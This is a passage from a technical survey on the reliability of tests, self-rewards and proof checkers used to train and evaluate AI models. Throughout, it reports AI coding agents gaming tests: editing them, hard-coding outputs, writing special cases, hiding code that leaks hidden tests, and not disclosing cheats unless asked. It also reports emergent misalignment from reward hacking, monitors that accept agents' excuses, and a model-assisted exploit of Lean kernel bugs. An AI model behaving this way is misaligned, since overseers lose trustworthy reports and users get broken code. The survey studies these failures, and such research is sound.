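Ordinary weak tests did much less harm in the most careful experiment on them, Zhang's *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky* (2026). Zhang trained two copies of a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen coding model on the same 250 MBPP tasks. The reward for one copy came from the original tests, about three per task, and the reward for the other came from about 105 additional tests per task. Zhang specified the main analyses in advance and repeated the experiment with five random seeds and two other model families.

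The original tests inflated the training reward by 8.4 points. After 400 steps, the model trained with the larger suites scored only 0.2 points higher on held-out tasks than the model trained with the original tests, with an upper bound of 0.75 on the difference. The share of wrongly rewarded programs did not grow during training, and models produced the same wrong outputs before any training. These results are consistent with the weak tests continuing to reward mistakes the model already made, without teaching it to look for weaknesses in the tests.

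Zhang also examined all 2,821 programs that the original tests had rewarded and the additional tests had rejected. About 48% had real bugs. The rest were rejected because the additional tests were faulty or did not fit the task, so a larger test suite should not be treated as ground truth. Zhang could predict which tasks would reward wrong programs by sampling 16 programs per task before training, with a rank correlation of 0.80. The experiments used short runs and small models, and Zhang does not claim that the result extends to larger ones.

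The quality of the tests hardly matters if the model can change them. *Countdown-Code* (2026) gave models an arithmetic puzzle in one file and its test in another, let them edit both, and counted an attempt as reward hacking when the test passed but the solution was wrong. According to Gupta and Joshi, two of eight models learned to do this through reinforcement learning alone. Six models had first been trained on example solutions, 1.2% of which contained cheating. Two of these models began to cheat within 100 steps, and their true accuracy collapsed. The section "Measurements of faulty code that passes its tests" covers how often finished coding agents game their tests.

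Model judges add their own weaknesses. In a study that Gupta and Joshi cite, a judge tended to approve answers with a stock opening phrase, and 94% of the trained model's outputs consisted of that phrase.

When a model writes the tests that supply its reward, it also needs a reward for writing good tests. *Co-Evolving LLM Coder and Unit Tester via Reinforcement Learning* (2025) trained a model to write both programs and tests. Rewarding a test only when all correct programs pass it measures just completeness. A reward that also depended on how wrong programs performed lowered one measure of test error from 42.2% to 36.5% and another from 14.7% to 9.1%. This training still needed labelled tests to establish which programs were correct.

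### Training on the model's own judgement

Some methods use no external check. They reward an answer if it agrees with the majority of the model's answers to the same question, or if the model assigned it a high probability. *How Far Can Unsupervised RLVR Scale LLM Training?* (He, Zuo and colleagues, 2026) reports that accuracy under such rewards consistently rose and then fell, and that the methods differed only in when the fall began.

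Rewards based on the majority answer can be mostly correct even when that answer is usually wrong, which makes the early gains less surprising. Gupta and Joshi report one experiment in which the majority answer was right on only 37% of questions at the start, yet 92% of the rewards were correct. Suppose a model gives 20 answers to a question. Four give the same wrong answer, two are right, and the other 14 are all different and wrong. The majority label is wrong, so the first six answers get the wrong reward. The other 14 correctly get 0, which makes 70% of the rewards correct.

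The four matching wrong answers each get an advantage of +2, while the two right answers and the scattered ones each get −0.5. Training on this question alone would make the matching wrong answer more common until the right answer disappeared. He, Zuo and colleagues call this process sharpening, in which the model's most likely answers become even more likely. Sharpening helps when those answers are mostly right. Average accuracy can hide the losses. Across three models in another study, it stayed flat or rose even though 21.6% of problems became unsolvable and only 0.7% became newly solvable.

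Training on many questions can also fail because a model that gives the same answer to every question has a unanimous majority on each and receives the full reward. *Collective Dynamics of Self-Reinforcement* (2026) argues that larger training sets are more dangerous because a change that affects all answers alike gains reward from every problem, while a change specific to one problem gains it only there. It cites an earlier finding that training was stable with up to 128 problems and consistently went wrong with 512 or more. Removing one tendency shared across answers did not prevent the loss of accuracy, because the instability moved to another.

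*Wrong Votes, Right Gradients* (2026) examines when majority votes can replace verification. It proposes testing whether the errors in the votes share a component across a batch of problems, because errors with nothing in common tend to cancel in the combined update.

In *When Self-Belief Misleads* (2026), a model trained on majority labels improved and then deteriorated quickly. Its performance was stable when the wrong labels were removed, which shows that they caused the deterioration. Removing them requires knowing the right answers, so this is not a remedy.

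However, a limited external check can be enough. In one experiment that Gupta and Joshi describe, the majority answer counted only if the proof assistant Lean accepted a proof of it. The model averaged 35.4% on nine benchmarks, compared with 35.6% with the correct answers as labels. In another experiment, correct labels for 20% of the problems prevented collapse if the method chose the problems that most needed labels, but not if it chose them at random.

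### Models that improve under random rewards

A 2025 result makes it harder to attribute a model's improvement to its reward. Researchers trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B with random rewards, and according to Gupta and Joshi its accuracy on MATH-500 rose by 21.4 points, compared with 29.1 points with correct rewards. Llama and OLMo2 models gained little from random rewards or got worse, and the Qwen model's gains largely vanished on AIME 2025, a newer set of problems.

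Random rewards favour no answer over any other, so on average the updates should cancel. The original study attributed the gain to clipping, a cap on how far one update can change a probability. The cap acts unevenly and can strengthen habits the model already has, in this case reasoning in the style of code. Another explanation is that the model had already seen the test problems. Given the first 60% of each MATH-500 problem, it could complete 54.6% of them, while Llama-3.1-8B could complete 3.8%. *Spurious Rewards Paradox* (2026) therefore proposes that random rewards lead the model to retrieve stored answers. *Exploration vs Exploitation* (2025) found gains in other model families too. According to Gupta and Joshi, it considers the clipping effect too small to provide a signal and attributes the gains to the strength of the model.

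*Probe with Participation Trophies* (2026) tested two checkpoints of the same OLMo-2 model, one from the end of its main training and one from after a short further stage. Both learned from the same stored answers with the same random rewards, but the outcomes differed. The quality of the rewarded answers was identical and can't explain the difference, so something the model acquired in the further stage must have mattered.

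A rise in accuracy after training doesn't by itself show that the model learned anything from the reward. An experiment also needs a comparison run that is identical except that its rewards are random. It should use more than one model family and problems newer than the models. Of the 46 studies in Gupta and Joshi's survey that trained a model, 44 used a Qwen model.

The coding experiments meet this standard to different degrees. Rad and colleagues have the required comparison, because one of their runs had false acceptance and rejection rates of 50%, which makes the reward random. That run gained 0.6 points and the run with correct rewards gained 8.0, so nearly all the improvement came from accurate verdicts. Egashira and colleagues used two model families and generated their arithmetic problems, so memorised answers are unlikely to explain their results. Zhang's two runs differed only in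 their tests, so any effect unrelated to the reward should appear in both. The comparison between them is therefore sound, but how much the tests contributed to either run's result is unknown.

Plesner and colleagues also trained Qwen3 8B on GPQA, a set of difficult science questions. Its best score rose from 54.0% to 60.0% with correct rewards and to 60.3% with rewards reversed in 30% of groups. Without a random-reward run, it is unclear whether the training tolerated errors well or the reward contributed little to either gain. It is also unclear how much the reward contributed to a well-known majority-voting result, in which Qwen2.5-Math-7B rose from 12.9% to 40.2% on AIME 2024, because that model had probably seen those problems too.

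### What else a model learns when it learns to cheat

In November 2025, Anthropic published *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL*, by MacDiarmid and colleagues. They gave a model documents describing ways to cheat coding tests, then trained it on coding environments from Anthropic's production training in which such cheating was possible. The model learned to cheat, and it also began to misbehave in evaluations unrelated to passing tests, for example by deceiving people, cooperating with harmful requests and sabotaging code meant for safety research. This spread from a narrow bad habit to bad conduct in general is called "emergent misalignment".

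Safety training on ordinary chat prompts made the model behave well in conversation, but some misbehaviour remained when it worked as an agent. Preventing the cheating, using more varied safety training, and inoculation prompting all worked better. Inoculation prompting tells the model during training that exploiting the tests is acceptable in this setting. The model still cheats, but it is less likely to learn cheating as part of a generally harmful character.

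A follow-up, *Reward Hacking Without Egregious Misalignment in an RL-Only Setting*, used a different method and found that cheating generalized much less. Its model learned to cheat through reinforcement learning without first reading documents about cheating. The model sometimes found new ways to cheat in unfamiliar environments, but it did not become broadly misaligned. This suggests that the documents contributed to Anthropic's result, though only an experiment that varied the documents alone could establish this.

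Whether the mitigations work is also disputed. *Conditional misalignment* (2026) argues that common interventions can hide misalignment, so that a model passes standard evaluations but still misbehaves when a prompt resembles its training.

It is unclear whether ordinary weak tests carry this risk. The wrongly rewarded programs in Zhang's experiment looked like honest attempts with bugs, and nothing in the training presented them as cheating. Zhang suggests that the sense of cheating links reward hacking to wider misbehaviour, but did not test whether training without it is safe.

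## Measurements of faulty code that passes its tests

Coding agents can write more code than anyone has time to read, so developers often accept a program because its tests pass. Some of those programs are faulty, and letting the model make more attempts cannot compensate for a checker that accepts wrong answers. To measure how common these faulty programs are, researchers check passing programs again, for example with more tests or human review.

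### Visible and held-out tests

Zhao, Srikanth and colleagues (2026), in *SpecBench*, grade each program with two test suites. The agent can read and run the visible tests, each of which covers one feature. It never sees the held-out tests, which combine features. For an SQL database, the visible tests cover joining tables, grouping rows and filtering groups separately, while a held-out test may need all three in one query. The written specification requires the features to work together, so a correct program passes both suites. The measure is

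gap = visible pass rate − held-out pass rate

and Zhao and colleagues treat any positive gap as reward hacking.

The 30 tasks range from a JSON parser, about 1,500 lines in the reference version, to an operating system kernel, at about 110,000 lines. The agents were OpenAI's Codex running GPT-5.2-Codex, Anthropic's Claude Code running Claude Opus 4.6, and the open-source tool OpenCode running several other models. In each run, an outer search program repeatedly prompted the agent to improve its code and selected which version to build on.

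Visible scores were close to 100% in most settings, but held-out scores varied widely. Claude Code's held-out scores were 43 to 48 points lower than its visible scores under all three search strategies.

Gaps were larger for larger programs. According to the abstract, the gap grows by 28 percentage points for every tenfold increase in code size. In the body of the paper, the figure is about 27 points and describes the 90th percentile, which only the worst tenth of runs exceed. At that rate, the 90th percentile would rise by about 50 points between the smallest task and the largest. But the fit has an R² of 0.21, so size accounts for only about a fifth of the variation and is a poor predictor of the gap on any one task.

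The typical gap stayed above zero throughout longer searches, and the largest gaps often grew in later steps. If the agent happens to write a program that exploits the visible tests, a search that keeps the version with the best visible score will keep that program.

On the C compiler task, Codex first wrote a genuine compiler of 7,900 lines. Later in the same run, it compiled the visible test programs with GCC, an existing compiler, and stored their outputs in a 2,900-line table. The resulting program looks up its input in the table and produces code that prints the stored output. The search strategy, AIDE, selected this version because it scored higher on the visible tests.

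| Program | Visible tests passed | Held-out tests passed | Gap in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Table of stored outputs | 97% | 0% | 97 |
| Genuine compiler from the same run | 53% | 43% | 10 |
| SQL database with a separate handler for each feature | 100% | 35% | 65 |
| Claude's C Compiler, from a separate project | 97.8% | 83.3% | 14.5 |

All four authors work at Weco AI, which develops AIDE, and three of them wrote the paper that introduced it. The results don't clearly favour AIDE. Codex got its best held-out score with AIDE, but OpenCode had its largest gap with it.

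### What the gap measures

An agent can produce a gap without gaming the tests. It can get each feature of a database working by rerunning the visible tests, but the database can still fail when a query combines features. The SQL database in the table failed this way because its grouping code could not find columns that a join had introduced. Zhao and colleagues write that the agent was not deliberately hacking, and they found that deliberate exploits were rare, but their definition counts the whole 65-point gap as reward hacking.

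The results for weaker models also fit this explanation. Models that scored lower on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, had larger gaps because they did about as well as stronger models on the visible tests but much worse on the held-out tests. A model that is worse at designing large programs would produce this pattern without cheating. Such programs are still hard for strong models. In *ProgramBench* (2026), where models rebuild existing programs from scratch, the best-scoring model, Claude Opus 4.7, passed at least 95% of the tests on only 3.0% of tasks.

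Claude's C Compiler serves as a partial control. Claude Opus 4.6 wrote it under human supervision, in a project that tested it against a collection of over 900 C programs from GCC. Nobody developed it against SpecBench's visible tests, so its gap of 14.5 points can't come from gaming them. Almost all of the gap comes from invalid programs that the compiler should reject but compiles, such as one that declares the same variable twice. GCC's collection checks only that valid programs give the right output. The gap therefore looks more like an ordinary omission that no test had exposed than reward hacking against that collection, which is how Zhao and colleagues interpret it.

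A small gap between a program's pass rates on visible and held-out tests can be misleading, since a program that fails every test has a gap of zero. The held-out pass rate is the better measure of whether a program works. The gap measures how much the visible tests overstate that rate.

### Tests that no correct program can pass

Deliberate cheating is easier to identify if honest work can't succeed. *ImpossibleBench* (Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini, 2025) changes the tests of existing coding tasks so that they contradict the written specification. Suppose the specification asks for a median function that averages the two middle values. A "one-off" task changes a single expected value, so that the test for [1, 2, 3, 4] expects 3 instead of 2.5. A "conflicting" task keeps the original test and adds the altered one, so the function would have to return both 2.5 and 3 for the same list. The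 agent is instructed to follow the specification, leave the tests alone, and stop and explain if a test is wrong, so any pass counts as cheating.

On 349 tasks from SWE-bench Verified, a human-screened subset of SWE-bench, GPT-5 cheated on 76% of the one-off versions and 54% of the conflicting versions. On 103 short competition problems from LiveCodeBench, it cheated on only 2.9% of the one-off versions. Agents cheated by editing the tests or by writing code that checked for the test input, counted how often the test had called a function, or returned an object that compared as equal to anything. Claude models mostly edited the tests, while GPT-5 and o3 used all four methods.

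More capable models generally cheated more, although Claude Opus 4.1 and Sonnet 4 cheated less than the older Sonnet 3.7. Models also cheated more on the impossible versions of easier tasks. If lack of skill caused the cheating, both patterns would be reversed. The first pattern is also the opposite of SpecBench's result, so the two benchmarks evidently measure different things.

A pass on an impossible task is imperfect evidence that the model meant to cheat. On a one-off task, the model may take the test as a correction to the specification. In one case, Claude Opus 4.1 justified the behaviour that a test required as "backward compatibility", and Zhong and colleagues could not tell whether this was an excuse or a misunderstanding. Intent is clearer on conflicting tasks. The cheating rate also depends heavily on how the instructions are worded. On the conflicting LiveCodeBench tasks, GPT-5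 cheated 92% of the time under a looser prompt and 1% under the strictest. The loosest prompt told the model both to follow the specification and to pass all the tests, so a high rate under that prompt partly reflects which of two incompatible instructions the model chose.

Some of the benchmark's own tests are faulty. *It's Just a Small Weapon* (2026) excluded 54 of 348 one-off SWE-bench tasks and 66 of 348 conflicting ones because the altered test file no longer compiled, failed when loaded, or lacked a necessary file. The original quality control could not catch these faults because it checked that the known correct fix failed the altered tests, which also happens when the test file is broken. The faults could have raised or lowered the published cheating rates, since an agent that repaired a broken test file would count as cheating, while one that tried to cheat by writing a special case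 would still fail.

Newer models have not all stopped cheating. Ghosh (2026), in *Truthgate*, tested three Claude 5.5 models on the LiveCodeBench tasks.

| Model | One-off tasks passed by cheating | All impossible tasks passed by cheating |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 39 of 90 (43%) | 39 of 180 (21.7%) |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 5 of 90 (5.6%) | 5 of 180 (2.8%) |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 2 of 60 (3.3%) | 2 of 120 (1.7%) |

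All these passes came from code with a special case for the altered test. Across these runs and a second set in which the prompt included a notice of monitoring, Ghosh counted 55 cheats. In 16, the agent wrote the special case into its first version, before running any tests. The number of failed test runs did not predict which agents would cheat. At least on these short tasks, agents were not turning to cheating after honest attempts had failed.

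When Ghosh asked for a final report, the agent disclosed the special case in all 55 instances. Without such a request, Sonnet and Opus had mentioned it in none of their 52 instances.

On the SWE-bench tasks, an agent's history also affects how often it cheats by editing the tests. *The Memory Trap* (2026) gave agents memories of earlier, harmless sessions. The share of sessions in which the agent passed this way rose from 21% to 68% for Claude Opus 4.8, but only from 11% to 14% for Claude Fable 5.

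### Faults in tests that people wrote

These experiments need correct held-out tests, but audits of popular benchmarks show that many human-written tests are wrong. EvalPlus, an early effort from 2023, produced HumanEval+, whose longer test suites exposed wrong programs that the original tests had accepted. Later audits of SWE-bench have mostly found tests that reject correct programs.

SWE-bench grades a model's patch with tests from the original fix, which the model does not see. In 2024, OpenAI had engineers screen 1,699 SWE-bench tasks and kept 500 as SWE-bench Verified. In February 2026, OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* reported an audit of 138 tasks that its o3 model had failed to solve consistently in 64 runs. At least six engineers reviewed each task. They found serious faults in the tests or descriptions of about 82 tasks (59.4%).

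In 35.5% of the audited tasks, the tests required a particular implementation. One test file loads a function called `get_annotation`, which the task description never mentions, so a patch that solves the problem with a differently named function fails immediately. In another 18.8%, the tests checked for behaviour that the description left out. One task describes a single bug, but its tests come from a change that fixed three. Such tests reject correct patches even when all their expected values are right, because they check for more than the specification requires.

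The 59.4% applies only to tasks that a strong model often failed. If all the other tasks were sound, the share for the full benchmark would be about 16%. This selection also let the audit find false rejections but few false acceptances. When a weak test accepts a wrong patch, the task looks solved, so it would not be in the sample.

False rejections can also favour models that have memorised the benchmark. GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that OpenAI considered almost impossible to solve from their descriptions. In one task, the tests require an `edit_only` parameter that the description does not explicitly specify. The model's reasoning shows that it recalled the parameter from a later release of the software. A model not trained on that release could write an equally good fix and fail the tests.

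OpenAI recommended SWE-bench Pro, a newer set of longer tasks, as a replacement. It withdrew that advice in July 2026, after its *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* estimated that about 30% of the 731 public tasks were broken. An automated filter flagged 286 tasks for review. Investigator agents, with a researcher making the final decision, judged 200 of them broken (27.4% of the benchmark), and human engineers judged 249 broken (34.1%).

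This audit did look for false acceptances. The agent review found that 4.1% of all tasks had tests too weak to catch an incomplete fix, and the engineers put the figure at 9.4%. The other three types of fault (overly strict tests, missing requirements and misleading descriptions) mainly cause false rejections. Weak tests may still be undercounted, because the filter used failed attempts as one signal.

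The best score on these tasks rose from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. If 27.4% of the tasks are broken, a model that solved only the sound tasks would score at most 72.6%, so at least 7.7 points of the top score come from broken ones. A model can pass a broken task by guessing an unstated requirement, remembering the original fix or submitting an incomplete fix that the tests accept, and the score does not show which happened.

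### Patches that maintainers would reject

Tests check what a patch does, but a project's maintainers decide whether to add it to their code. METR (2026), a non-profit organisation that evaluates AI models, asked four maintainers of three projects in SWE-bench Verified to review 296 patches from five models, including Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5. The maintainers did not know whether a person or a model had written each patch.

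As a baseline, the maintainers also reviewed 47 human patches that the projects had already accepted, and they accepted only 68% of them. METR therefore divided each model's acceptance rate by 0.68, so that a model with 34% of its patches accepted would score 50%. After this adjustment, the acceptance rate was on average 24 percentage points lower than the test pass rate. About half of the patches that passed the tests would not have been merged. Without the adjustment, the difference was 35 points.

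Not all the rejected patches were faulty. Maintainers rejected some because they did not fix the issue or broke other code, and these are false acceptances by the tests. They rejected others for poor style or for ignoring the project's conventions, which the tests do not check. Unlike human contributors, the models could not revise their patches after a review, so METR does not claim that they were incapable of writing acceptable ones.

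For just one of 27 issues, maintainers would have accepted a patch that the tests had rejected. This rate isn't directly comparable with OpenAI's 59.4% because the samples differ. OpenAI examined tasks that a strong model kept failing, where faulty tests are a likely cause, while METR examined individual failed patches, many of which were probably just wrong. METR's sample is also small enough that the true rate could be as high as about 19%.

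The human patches in this comparison changed about 17 lines on average. An earlier METR comparison covered changes of over 500 lines, so the two results are not directly comparable. That earlier comparison used 18 tasks and one model, with METR's own staff as reviewers. Neither comparison covers models from 2026.

### Correct code that the agent did not write

An agent can also pass the tests by finding the answer. The code may then be correct, and further tests will not expose the problem. In *Maintaining Benchmarks Against Increasingly Capable Agents*, Luo, Luu and colleagues (2026) examined 3,810 successful attempts on five benchmarks, including SWE-bench Pro, which their employer, Scale AI, created. Model judges read each attempt and classed it as a violation only if there was evidence that the agent had knowingly used a shortcut that affected its grade. The most common shortcut was to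 look in the project's version history, which in some tasks still contained the original fix.

| Model | SWE-bench Pro tasks with a violation | Tasks compared |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 24% | 49 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 73% | 49 |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 11% | 36 |
| GPT-5.1 | 2% | 104 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 68% | 104 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 0% | 96 |

Luo and colleagues did not give every model the same access to the network and the version history, so the table doesn't isolate a difference between the models. They did test another explanation for the fall from Fable 5 to Fable 5.1. A model that stops copying answers may fail those tasks, which removes them from the comparison. On the 36 tasks that Fable 5.1 also passed, Fable 5 had violations on 67%, so this effect explains only about seven percentage points of the fall. The rate also depends on the benchmark. GPT-5.6 Sol's rate was only 13% on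 Terminal-Bench 2.1, a set of command-line tasks.

In June, METR (2026) tried to estimate GPT-5.6 Sol's time horizon, the length of task that the model completes half the time, measured by how long a skilled person would take. METR detected more cheating than in any other public model it had tested with the same agent software. In one task, the model hid code in its intermediate submissions that revealed the hidden tests. In another, it extracted source code that contained the expected answer. The time horizon estimate depends almost entirely on how METR scores these attempts.

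| Treatment of attempts with cheating | Estimated time horizon | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count them as failures, METR's usual method | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Leave them out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count them as successes | over 270 hours | not stated |

Each way of handling the attempts relies on a doubtful assumption. Counting them as failures underestimates the model's ability if it could have solved some of the tasks honestly. Counting them as successes credits the model with work it did not do. Leaving them out removes all the data for several of the long tasks that matter most to the estimate. METR considers none of the three figures robust. It concluded from other benchmark scores and the long-term trend that the model was not far ahead of its competitors.

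### Remedies and their costs

Hiding the tests is the most effective way to stop an agent from exploiting them. In Zhong and colleagues' experiments, it reduced cheating to almost zero. It also lowered scores on the original, solvable tasks, because agents could no longer use the tests to find their own mistakes. Hiding the tests also makes an incomplete specification more damaging, because agents can't get the missing details from the tests. For example, an agent that could see the test for `get_annotation` would know which name to use.

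A compromise is to let the agent work with some tests and use others only for the final decision, as SpecBench does. The held-out tests must stay out of the search, because a developer who keeps generating programs until one passes them is selecting for those tests too. Writing them also takes a lot of work. SpecBench has 2,783 held-out tests, compared with 1,779 visible ones. To confirm that a correct solution passes, it also has a complete reference program for every task, which a team building something new would not have.

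Giving the agent more tests has had mixed results. When Zhao and colleagues added tests of combined features to the visible suites, the gap for the SQL database fell from 35 points to 9, though that task has only 11 held-out tests, so each is worth about nine points. The gap rose by 25 points on the C compiler and barely changed on several other tasks. Zhao and colleagues conclude that extra tests help an agent that has the skill but lacks the information, and that some combinations are hard to implement. Even hundreds of tests can all omit the same requirement, as happened with Claude's C Compiler. Extra tests can also be wrong. Zhang found that about half of the programs rejected only by the larger test suites had no real bug.

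Making the tests read-only takes little effort and keeps scores for honest solutions high. It worked well for Claude Opus 4.1, which mostly cheated by editing tests, but it can't stop an agent from writing special cases for the tests into its program. None of the 55 cheats that Ghosh recorded left an edited test, so read-only tests wouldn't have prevented any of them.

Instructions are cheap as well, and their effect can be large. Claude Sonnet 5.5 cheated on 22 of 60 one-off tasks under the standard prompt. Ghosh added one sentence to the prompt and repeated the same tasks:

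| Added sentence | Tasks passed by cheating, of 60 |
|---|---|
| None | 22 |
| An AI reviewer will read the transcript | 8 |
| A person will review the work | 6 |
| The session is recorded | 6 |
| Do not write special cases for tests | 1 |

Honest passes on the original tasks did not change. Zhong and colleagues got a similar effect by letting agents stop and flag a task for human attention. GPT-5's cheating rate on conflicting SWE-bench tasks fell from 54% to 9% and o3's from 49% to 12%, though Claude Opus 4.1's fell much less. Instructions can only prevent behaviour that the agent is able to avoid, so they would not help an agent that can't make the features of a database work together. Agents also don't always follow them. In *ProgramBench*, three stronger models with internet access cheated on 20–36% of tasks, mostly by looking up the original source code, even though the prompt forbade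 it.

Another model can check an agent's work for cheating. In 2025, Claude monitors detected 86–89% of the cheating on LiveCodeBench tasks but only 42–65% on the larger SWE-bench tasks, where they sometimes accepted the agent's excuses. In Ghosh's experiments, Claude Sonnet 5.5 identified all 55 cheats, even when it saw only the agent's final report, while fixed rules caught 27. Those cheats were disclosed special cases in short programs, so the result is weak evidence about large projects.

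Asking an agent to review its own work is less reliable. In an earlier study, Zhao and colleagues had agents speed up routines for graphics chips and defined reward hacking as a gain on the public measure without a gain on a more realistic private one. When the agent reviewed its history after each improvement, the rate of reward hacking fell from 78.5% to 59.1%, but the same kind of review raised the rate from 44.1% to 64.8% on a set of optimisation problems.

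Human review covers requirements that no test checks, such as readability, but an expert has to spend time on every patch. A single reviewer's decision is also an uncertain check, since the maintainers in METR's study rejected almost a third of the human patches that their projects had once accepted.

A benchmark's maintainers can also repair a task once they find a shortcut, but Luo and colleagues report that a repair could block the recorded exploit and still leave the protected answer available by another route. They therefore ran new agents on each repaired task and judged the new passes by the same standard. After the final repairs, no new attempt reached the answer and the judges rated every new pass legitimate, but the procedure covered only three cases.

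## Mathematical proofs written by models and checked by Lean

Mathematicians use proof checkers partly because some arguments are too long for people to referee. In 1998, Thomas Hales and Samuel Ferguson announced a proof of the Kepler conjecture, which concerns the densest way to stack equal spheres. Twelve referees reviewed it for four years and ended up 99% sure it was correct, according to Xataka's *Si la pregunta es cómo podemos saber que una solución matemática* (2026). Hales then started a project to have a machine check the proof, which ran from January 2003 to August 2014. In 2026, language models wrote formal proofs millions of lines long within days or weeks, including one for a problem that had been open since 1859.

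### How Lean checks a proof

Lean is a programming language and a proof assistant. A person or a model writes a statement and then a proof, usually by calling tactics, which are small programs that work out the steps. Lean's front end translates this into a proof term, a complete record of the argument in Lean's basic logic. The kernel then checks the term against the statement and accepts the proof only if every step follows the rules of that logic.

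Lean's reference manual notes that bugs in tactics do not threaten soundness, because the kernel checks the terms that tactics produce. For example, the tactic `decide` proves statements that a calculation can settle, such as 83 × 97 = 8,051, by giving the kernel a term that relies on that calculation. If a faulty tactic produced a term for 83 × 97 = 8,061, the kernel would repeat the calculation, get a different number and reject the term. Lecture notes from MIT apply the same reasoning to language models, whose search for a proof can be arbitrarily complex and unreliable provided that the kernel checks the result.

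A proof also depends on its axioms, the statements that Lean accepts without proof. Of the three standard axioms, one makes two statements equal if each implies the other, another is a form of the axiom of choice, and the third lets mathematicians treat equivalent objects as equal. Lean can list every axiom a theorem depends on, which matters because an incomplete proof can still compile. If the author writes `sorry` in place of a missing step, the gap appears in the list as an extra axiom. An author can also declare a new axiom, even a false one, and use it to prove the theorem.

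The manual recommends stricter checks when the author may be trying to mislead, and it includes unreviewed AI-generated proofs in this category. Lean code can run arbitrary programs while it compiles, so a hostile file could change how Lean interprets a statement, or add a theorem that the kernel never checked. Lean4checker replays the stored proofs through the kernel, which catches simple attacks of this kind. For the highest risks, the manual recommends comparator. A trusted person first writes the statement in a separate file, called the challenge. Comparator then builds the submitted proof in a sandbox, exports it as plain data, runs the kernel on the export, and checks that the proof establishes the challenge statement.

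### What acceptance does not settle

Even after all these checks, the formal statement may not mean what its name suggests, and the kernel may contain a bug. The formal proof may also differ from the argument in any accompanying paper.

*Did you prove it?*, the Lean community's guide for people who claim a result, gives examples of misleading statements. Someone can prove a complicated statement named `TheRiemannHypothesis` that is not the Riemann hypothesis, or redefine the natural numbers so that a theorem looks like Fermat's Last Theorem but means something different. The kernel would correctly accept both proofs, just as it would accept a proof of a theorem about the wrong kind of median.

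Mathlib, Lean's shared library of mathematics, reduces this risk by including statements of several famous theorems and conjectures, and its maintainers have checked those statements. For any other claim, according to the guide, a Lean expert should confirm that the formal statement matches the mathematical one, which no kernel can do.

### A false proof that two checkers accepted

The Collatz conjecture is that every positive whole number eventually reaches 1 if you repeatedly halve it when it is even and triple it and add one when it is odd. On 25 July 2026, Ramana Kumar published a Lean "disproof" that he had produced with AI assistance. It contained no `sorry`. Lean's kernel accepted it, and so did nanoda, a separate Lean kernel that Chris Bailey wrote in Rust.

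The disproof was invalid. De Moura (2026), who created Lean and leads its development, explains in *Postmortem for Kernel Soundness Bug #14576* that it exploited two unrelated bugs. Lean's kernel failed to check one part of certain data-type definitions. Nanoda did check that part, but the old version Kumar used failed to verify a name in another kind of expression. The proof used an expression that this version wrongly accepted, and placed it in the part that Lean's kernel did not check.

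On 28 July, Kiran Gopinathan reduced the disproof to a short proof of "false", from which any statement follows. Lean's developers posted a fix an hour after his report. Nanoda's bug was already public, and Bailey's project had fixed it a week earlier, so the failure also depended on an out-of-date copy of Nanoda.

Kumar believes the timing was a coincidence but cannot rule out that the model had seen the report of nanoda's bug. Joachim Breitner, who reviewed Lean's fix, suggested instead that models have become strong enough to find such bugs. Either explanation weakens the usual argument for a second checker, that two programs written separately are unlikely to share a mistake. That argument holds for mistakes that turn up by chance, but a model that searches for anything both programs accept can combine a bug in one with a different bug in the other.

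Famous open problems are especially risky in this respect. If no valid disproof of the Collatz conjecture exists, *p* in the formula for repeated sampling is zero, and every accepted disproof is a false acceptance, however rarely the kernel errs. A long search can then succeed only by finding a fault in the checker.

Paulson (2026), a developer of the proof assistant Isabelle, used the case in *Why is it all in the kernel?* to question independent checking altogether. He wrote that he knew of no instance where an independent checker had caught a soundness error that a proof assistant's kernel had missed. Storing complete proofs so that another program can check them uses a lot of memory, and in his view the Collatz case showed that doing so had brought no benefit.

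De Moura's report, published two days later, contains evidence against this. Daniel Selsam of OpenAI had used an AI system specialised in cybersecurity to look for further mistakes in Lean's kernel. He found several, and nanoda caught all of them. This shows that the two kernels have mostly different faults, as an independent check requires. However, the bugs came from a deliberate search, so nanoda was not stopping a false proof that someone had put forward.

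A checker that copies the kernel's design offers less protection. Lean4lean, a kernel written in Lean itself, had the same bug as the official one because its code for handling data types was ported from the official kernel.

Paulson's other argument is that a kernel should contain only a few simple rules, and the Collatz case supports it better. Lean's kernel has built-in rules for complicated data types, including types defined in terms of themselves, and the bug was in the code for those rules. In systems such as HOL Light, the kernel has a few simple rules, and developers derive data types and recursive functions from them outside it, so a mistake in that outer code cannot make the kernel accept a false theorem. Paulson admits that the derivations are laborious, which helps explain why some developers extend the kernel instead.

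Some users proposed restricting metaprogramming instead, the feature that lets Lean code construct definitions directly. The Collatz proof needed this feature because Lean's ordinary front end would have rejected the faulty definition. De Moura rejected the proposal because an attacker can bypass the front end in other ways, such as by writing the compiled files by hand. The kernel therefore has to reject a bad definition whatever program produced it.

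Lean's developers also added the exploit to the Kernel Arena, a shared collection of tests for Lean checkers. In January, Breitner and Hanson (2026) had discussed the Arena's results, which listed only one case that nanoda wrongly accepted, and Breitner noted that nobody could use that error to prove something false. Those results did not predict July's failure because the Arena covers only the cases people have added to it.

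A proof that a checker is sound would cover all cases. *Lean4Lean* (2024) gives this as a reason to write a kernel in Lean, which can express both programs and proofs about them. In August 2026, lean4lean's proof did not yet cover the data types involved in the Collatz case. De Moura expects that completing the proof would have exposed the bug.

### The checks on the Riemann hypothesis

In 1859, Bernhard Riemann proposed that the zeros of what is now called the Riemann zeta function lie on a single line, apart from a well-understood set. The positions of these zeros determine how regularly the prime numbers are spread. On 20 November 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, announced that he had proved this conjecture, the Riemann hypothesis, with the company's model Claude. He also claimed a proof of the generalised version, which covers a wider family of functions called the Dirichlet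 L-functions.

Alpöge released a four-page statement and about 17 million lines of Lean, but no human-readable proof. Hindustan Times' *Anthropic mathematician claims he and Claude proved Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) reports that he said he was not yet an expert in the parts Claude had worked out, and warned that his account of them, based on a machine-written summary, "might make zero sense". The formal proof was therefore the only evidence for the claim.

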